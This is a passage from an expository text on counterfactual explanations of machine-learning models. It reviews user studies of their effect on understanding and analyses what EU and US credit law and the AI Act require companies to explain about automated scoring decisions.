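Kuhl and colleagues avoid the effects of prior knowledge by using a game that nobody could know beforehand. Players run a zoo for aliens and feed them up to six leaves from each of five plants. Based on these choices, a regression tree predicts the herd's growth rate, and the herd gains or loses up to ten animals. Players choose 12 times and see a summary of their choices after every second one. Some also see counterfactuals, which describe similar meals that would have given a different result.

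In the first study, the researchers ran two experiments with 45 people each, comparing a group that received counterfactuals with a control group that received only the summary. When growth depended on three plants, nobody in the control group finished with more than two aliens, the lowest number possible, while the counterfactual group's herds grew. When growth depended on two plants, some of the control group also learned to feed the aliens, but the counterfactual group still did better from the fifth choice onwards. In both experiments, the counterfactual group rated their feedback as more helpful than the control group did.

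In *For Better or Worse* (2023), Kuhl and colleagues used the simpler version to compare counterfactuals that describe better and worse outcomes. They divided 161 players into four groups. One learned which meals would have made the herd grow more, another learned which would have made it grow less, a third got one of each, and the fourth, the control group, got no counterfactuals. Players who learned about better outcomes had significantly larger herds than the control group from the fourth choice onwards, and by the eighth they were ahead of all the other groups. The mixed group also overtook the control group in the last five rounds. Players who learned only about worse outcomes did no better than the control group.

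This is good evidence that counterfactuals work as advice, but weaker evidence that they lead to understanding, because a player can copy the suggested meal without knowing why it is better. After the game, the researchers asked players which plants mattered and which didn't. Players who had learned about better outcomes got 6.6 out of 10 right, compared with 5.2 for those who had learned about worse ones. The control group scored 6.7, but this is probably too high because it leaves out players who said they didn't know. The groups' ratings of the feedback did not differ significantly.

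The direction also matters for interpreting the house-price experiment, where every counterfactual led to a lower price. The owner, who wants to know why his valuation isn't higher, would have received a description of an even cheaper house. His aim differs from that of the participants, though, who were trying to estimate prices rather than raise them.

A third experiment with the game, in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), tested whether counterfactuals should come from real data. Half of the 100 players saw the closest meal that would have given a better result, and the other half saw one taken from the model's training data. The players shown the closest meal learned more, though Kuhl and colleagues had expected the opposite, and again the groups' ratings didn't differ. The result may not carry over to houses, because players couldn't tell whether a meal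 for an alien was realistic, as a homeowner could with a house.

### Counterfactual against factual explanations

Warren and colleagues compared the two forms directly. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group got counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another got factual explanations, for example that he was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group learned only that he was over the limit. Participants predicted the app's verdict in 40 cases with feedback, then in 40 more without feedback or explanations.

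| | Counterfactual | Factual | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, summed ratings | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust, summed ratings | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's verdicts significantly better than the control group, but averaged fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. The factual group did not differ significantly from either. Even so, people were clearly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with factual ones, and trusted the app more.

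The factual explanations were also very limited, because they only repeated one value that was already on the screen. An attribution would have shown how much that value contributed to the prediction. The house-price experiment was a fairer comparison because it included SHAP scores, and it found no significant difference between them and either kind of counterfactual.

The app's formula calculates blood alcohol level as a number, but participants saw only whether it was over the limit. Warren and colleagues also found that, whichever explanation participants got, their predictions improved between the two phases only for cases about gender or a full stomach, not for those about weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. This is discouraging for regression, where important features are often quantities too, such as floor area and distance.

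Van der Waa and colleagues also reduced a number to two classes. Real advice would specify an insulin dose, but they used only "higher" and "lower", partly to avoid several possible foils. Both explanation styles were contrastive, so the study didn't strictly compare counterfactual with factual explanations. The rules resemble counterfactuals, and the past cases serve as surrogates.

In a separate experiment on understanding, with another 45 people, the rules helped participants identify the factor that had decided the advice. But neither style of explanation significantly improved their predictions of what the system would advise in new situations. People who had seen the rules rated their own understanding of the system higher than the control group did. Across all participants, though, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the system's advice (r = −0.007).

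### Where the results conflict

Players in the alien game learned much more with point counterfactuals than without them, and drivers' verdicts became slightly easier to predict. Point counterfactuals had no statistically significant effect for house prices, and the insulin rules didn't help people predict new advice. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people learn more by acting on explanations and seeing the results than by reading one explanation after another. This may partly explain the different results, but participants in the house-price experiment also got feedback on 40 houses.

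The tasks differed too. A counterfactual that leads to a better outcome gives a player something to try next, but it helps much less in predicting the price a model will give a new house with ten features. People in a house-price experiment also know something about houses already, so those who get no explanation have a better start than they would in a game about aliens.

Participants' ratings of the explanations are no more consistent. Players in the first alien experiments preferred the counterfactuals that helped them, but in the later ones, groups that performed differently gave similar ratings. Participants in the alcohol experiment strongly preferred counterfactuals to factual explanations, although both helped them about equally. A company that chooses explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore easily choose ones that teach customers nothing.

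Of these experiments, only those with houses and aliens gave participants a numerical output, and in all of them the researchers chose the foil. Nobody tested what happens when a person who expected 400 gets an explanation of why the model didn't predict 400.

Comparing a house with real ones is closer to how people ordinarily judge a price. Estate agents start from a similar property with a known value and adjust for the differences. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method. Its program changes the comparable property step by step until it matches the one in question, and shows the model's price at each step. Starting from the colleague's house at 400, reducing the area to 100 m² gives 340, removing the second bathroom gives 320, and moving the house from 15 to 10 km from the centre brings the price back to 340.

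In user studies, people made more accurate estimates and gave narrower ranges with this method than with unadjusted comparable cases, a linear regression or simple linear adjustments. The steps also show which differences push the price in opposite directions, which a bare list of features would not. In a model with interactions, however, the amount for each step depends on the order of the steps, so two explanations with the same starting house and final price could assign different amounts to the bathroom.

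## What the law asks for and whether counterfactuals supply it

Some companies have to explain their models' outputs by law, whether or not the explanations teach people anything. Most of the relevant rules concern decisions about individuals, and lending is the standard case. Suppose the owner applies for a loan to pay for his extension. The lender gets a credit score from an agency and refuses anyone below 500. The agency's fictional formula is

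score = 440 + 4 × monthly income (in hundreds of euros) + 6 × years in current job − 30 × late payments − 40 for living in a district with many defaults.

The owner earns 2,500 euros a month, has been in his job for five years, has two late payments on record and lives in such a district. His score is 440 + 100 + 30 − 60 − 40 = 470.

The score is a regression output, and the refusal comes from comparing it with a cut-off. He can therefore ask why the model gave him 470, or why the lender refused him. Each company may refer him to the other, since the agency didn't refuse the loan and the lender didn't calculate the score.

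### When a score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people special rights when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether a score alone can be such a decision.

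A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court didn't accept that this settled the matter. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court interpreted the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The score also had a significant effect on applicants, because the German court had found that banks almost always refuse the loan if the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On a narrower reading, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it had decided nothing,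 and the lender couldn't explain it because lenders generally don't have the information.

The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. German law, for example, allowed lenders to use scores based partly, but not solely, on addresses, and the person had to be told beforehand.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. Whether a score counts as a decision thus depends on what lenders do with it. The owner's 470 is a decision if the lender refuses nearly everyone below 500, but it may not be if another lender treats it as one consideration among many.

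The ruling leaves a practical difficulty for counterfactuals, because working out what would have changed the refusal requires both the agency's formula and the lender's cut-off. Lenders usually lack the formula, as the Court noted, and an agency may not know the cut-off. It could tell the owner what would raise his score to the cut-off of 500 only if he or the lender supplied that figure. Without it, the agency can still explain why he scored 470 rather than some other number.

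It is also uncertain whether the ruling would cover the valuation of his house. A bank might rely just as heavily on a valuation of 340, but SCHUFA's score predicted a person's behaviour, while the valuation predicts the price of a building.

### Understanding, contesting and altering a decision

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Article 22(3) lets them give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Neither article expressly mentions an explanation of the particular decision. Recital 71 does, but recitals are part of the preamble and don't create rights on their own.

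Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017, before the GDPR began to apply, that it contained no binding right to such an explanation. They suggested that companies could provide counterfactuals anyway, to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future.

The owner might learn, for instance, that his score would have been 500 with one late payment instead of two. This tells him that late payments counted. If one of those payments wasn't actually late, he also learns that correcting the record would reverse the refusal, which gives him a strong reason to contest it. A different counterfactual, such as an income of 3,250 euros instead of 2,500, would be more useful as advice about the future.

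Counterfactuals are legally attractive because a company can provide them without teaching a layperson how the model works or revealing most of its formula. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that such a minimal explanation may be insufficient for someone who needs to know how the system works or its rationale. They also accepted that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias.

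### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU took a different view of the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

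An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't explain how it had reached her score. It gave her nothing new after the ruling, but when she tried to have the ruling enforced, the city of Vienna refused on the ground that the agency had done enough.

The Vienna court that heard her challenge appointed an expert, who thought that the agency should provide at least:

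- the personal data it had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The last item matters for counterfactuals because if the owner's agency put all incomes from 2,400 to 2,700 euros in one band, a raise of 100 euros would leave his score unchanged. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the explanation was accurate.

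The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and its result, mainly because they can't effectively contest a decision without understanding its grounds. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the model is complex.

A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A simpler formula can still be useful. Many applicants could follow the formula for the owner's score with a sentence of help, but an ensemble of several hundred trees would be much harder to follow.

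### Whether a counterfactual is enough

In one paragraph of the judgment, the CJEU comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. It says the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says such information "could in particular be appropriate". That phrase isn't in the judgment, and the press release doesn't bind the Court.

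The judgment's wording is more favourable to counterfactuals in one respect, because it allows that such information might be sufficient. But it presents this as one possibility among others, limits the remark to profiling of the kind in CK's case, and leaves the assessment to the national court. The formal ruling, which summarises the duty, doesn't mention variations. A company can therefore cite the judgment in support of counterfactuals, but not as proof that every counterfactual is sufficient.

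A single nearest counterfactual would probably not satisfy the Court, which requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used. "With one fewer late payment, you would have scored 500" shows the owner that late payments matter, but leaves out his income, his job and his district. He would also need at least a list of these.

The Court's own description fits a broader kind of answer. It refers to variations in the data taken into account, without requiring the changes to be small or within the person's control. For the owner, the agency could provide this list:

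- 100 euros more a month would have added 4 points.
- One more year in the job would have added 6.
- One late payment fewer would have added 30.
- Living in a different district would have added 40.

From this list he can see which data counted and how much, and he can work out what would have brought him to 500. Because the score is linear, the list also discloses the agency's whole formula in plain words, so it is intelligible but no longer keeps the model secret. With a more complicated model, the list would reveal less and would be reliable only for cases close to his own.

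CK's case also raised a question that no change in her data could answer. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment that led to the refusal had found her not creditworthy. The Court held that, if the Vienna court established this discrepancy, the agency would have to explain why the two results differed. This is a contrastive question about two calculations for the same person, so telling CK that a different address would have improved her score would not answer it. If both calculations used the same data, the explanation must lie in the procedure, as it does when a company refits its model and an unchanged house gets a new price.

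A counterfactual is therefore one suitable way to explain a decision and may sometimes be enough. But when the dispute is about the procedure itself, the company has to explain the procedure.

### What happens to trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if that would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see.

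This weakens one of the practical arguments for counterfactuals. In 2017, they seemed to give people something useful without a dispute over secrecy. They can still do that, but a company can no longer settle the matter by declaring the rest secret, because a judge may examine the model even if the customer can't. The procedure also makes it possible to check an explanation against the real calculation, even when the check requires other customers' scores.

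The judgment doesn't give CK a right to check everything herself. The Court separated the accuracy of her personal data, which she can verify under the general right of access, from the explanation of the logic. The owner could likewise use the right of access to check his record for a late payment that never happened, but a court may have to confirm on his behalf whether the agency really deducts 30 points for one.

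### Principal reasons in American credit law

US law takes a more factual approach. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a statement of reasons. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the statement must be "specific" and indicate the "principal reason(s)". Under Regulation B, the lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. It must also name the factors that lowered the score.

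Whether an applicant's score on a factor counts as low depends on what it is compared with. The official commentary on Regulation B lets the lender pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who were at or slightly above the cut-off. It also accepts other methods that give similar results. The two averages are different reference inputs, and the choice between them affects the reasons the lender gives.

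Suppose the average applicant earns 2,800 euros, has been in the job for six years and has one late payment, and 20% of applicants live in a district with many defaults. Those who only just passed earn 2,900 euros on average, have five years in the job and 1.8 late payments, and 80% of them live in such districts. The owner's score then breaks down as follows:

| Factor | Against all applicants (average 550) | Against those who just passed (average 500) |
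|---|---|---|
| Income | −12 | −16 |
| Years in job | −6 | 0 |
| Late payments | −30 | −6 |
| District | −32 | −8 |
| Total | −80 | −30 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are his district and his late payments under the first comparison, and his income and his district under the second. Both pairs are accurate, but the second is closer to what he wants to know, because it explains why the lender refused him rather than narrowly accepting him.

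The table also shows how principal reasons differ from counterfactuals. It is a correct counterfactual that five more years in his job would bring the owner to 500. But length of employment isn't a reason he scored lower than those who just passed, since they have also been in their jobs for five years. A notice that gives insufficient income as the principal reason, in turn, needn't include the fact that another 750 euros a month would have been enough.

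The CFPB's circular *Adverse Action Notification Requirements in Connection with Credit Decisions* (2022) took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, together with many other documents. Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* reports that some of these also interpreted the Act or Regulation B, and that a statement on immigration status was withdrawn in January 2026.

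Withdrawing a circular doesn't repeal the law it interprets, so lenders still have a duty to give specific principal reasons. They no longer have the bureau's official confirmation that using a complex model doesn't excuse them from that duty. A trade column by Liput (2026), *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message, but the number may be a mistake for 2022-03, the withdrawn circular.

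Colorado has chosen a third form of disclosure. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks there must show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The owner would then see a false late payment immediately. But he couldn't tell from the data alone whether it lowered his score by 3 points or 30, so he wouldn't know whether correcting it would change the outcome.

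### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

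Article 86 covers some cases that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions miss, because the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. It could still apply if a loan officer refuses the owner after considering his score along with other evidence. The phrase "main elements" is closer to the American principal reasons than to a counterfactual, although the article doesn't prevent a lender from adding a counterfactual.

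The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, here the lender. This may recreate the difficulty from the SCHUFA case, since the lender might know that the score was decisive without knowing how the agency calculated it. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since the 2025 judgment, the GDPR has provided a fairly extensive one for solely automated decisions.

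It is harder to determine when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A 2026 amendment (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and most duties attached to those systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among these uses. The amendment does not change Article 86, which is outside the postponed chapter, so read in isolation, the article has applied since August 2026.

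Two other provisions make it doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. If a system was already in use before that date, the Act covers the organisation operating it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Every credit-scoring system in use today falls into this group. The more plausible reading is that a refused applicant can't rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, although the wording leaves room for argument.

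Even after that date, the transitional rule could keep older systems outside the Act for years. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. Much may depend on whether refitting a model to new data counts as a significant change in its design. If it doesn't, an agency could update the model's coefficients every year without giving the owner any right under Article 86.

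### Who chooses the contrast

All these rules leave the company considerable freedom to choose what to mention. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan made this a central objection in a 2020 paper on the hidden assumptions behind counterfactuals and principal reasons. They call both "feature-highlighting explanations", since both mention a few features and withhold the others. As Ferrario and Loi report, the paper recognises the advantages of such explanations, including that they protect companies' intellectual property. But it argues that they rely on several easily overlooked assumptions.

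One assumption is that the model is "stable over time, monotonic, and limited to ...". The last part fails for regression, and often for lending too, because a lender sets terms as well as deciding whether to lend. Suppose the owner's lender charges 9% interest for scores from 500 to 539 and 6% from 540. A counterfactual with a target of 500 shows him only how to get the 9% loan. For the 6% loan he needs 70 more points, which would take an extra 1,750 euros a month, compared with 750 to reach 500. If the lender chooses the foil, the owner may never learn that the 540 threshold exists.

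Another assumption is that dividing each change by the feature's typical variation in the data is a fair way to compare changes in different features. If incomes among all applicants typically vary by 1,000 euros and late payments by one, a raise of 750 euros counts as 0.75 and removing a late payment as 1, so the raise is the nearest counterfactual. If the agency uses only people in the owner's occupation, whose incomes vary by 500 euros, the raise counts as 1.5 and removing a late payment is nearer. Neither calculation measures which change would be easier for him.

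To find out, the agency would have to ask about his career prospects and family circumstances. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because such explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy by helping them make their own choices, but a company can tailor them only by intruding further into people's lives or by deciding for them what they can manage. The company may also overlook a change's effects beyond the loan, and staying in a job five more years for the sake of a credit score could be very bad advice.

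A defender of counterfactuals can answer that every short explanation involves selection. The two American comparisons produced different reasons for the owner without any counterfactual, and a complete explanation is often a formula that the Court of Justice considers insufficient by itself. This is a fair objection to simply replacing counterfactuals with principal reasons, but it doesn't show that the company should make the selection.

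The better response is to let the applicant choose the target score and the features to vary. But Barocas and colleagues point to a conflict between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. Companies will resist giving applicants this choice, partly because applicants could use the answers to manipulate their scores. In the EU, the 2025 judgment at least leaves an authority or court to resolve the conflict.

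Wachter and colleagues suggested making counterfactuals binding. A company that had to honour its advice would also have a reason to choose that advice carefully. Ferrario and Loi object that the proposal doesn't specify what kind of contract this would be, or whether it could work for a company with hundreds of customers asking for counterfactuals every semester.

### Passing the test and disputing it

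A counterfactual shows what the model requires, but not why it should require it. The owner can reach 500 by earning another 750 euros a month, but the agency will still deduct 40 points from everyone in his district, and he may have wanted to object to that deduction. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues describe a loan experiment with 252 people, whose comments revealed an unmet need for justification of the explanations.

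The explanation should include the district, even though advice on raising the score would leave it out, because the Court of Justice treats contesting the decision as the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h). The owner would have scored 510 in another district, so the deduction for the district was enough on its own to cause the refusal.

Even this counterfactual proves only that the district decided his own refusal, not that the deduction is unfair. The agency may reply that defaults are more common there. If he suspects indirect discrimination, he needs to know who lives in the affected districts, how the rule changes approval rates for different groups, and whether the agency could predict repayment as well without it.

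American regulators have the same concern about less obvious features. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. A notice that gives "length of employment" as a principal reason would be specific and accurate even if that factor mainly stood in for something the lender is not allowed to consider.

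Detecting this requires data on many applicants. A single refused customer doesn't have these data, and the company usually can't give them to him without violating other people's privacy. If the company claims that its explanation would reveal them, a supervisory authority or court can obtain them under the procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. The owner's counterfactual about the district could give the authority or court a reason to look.
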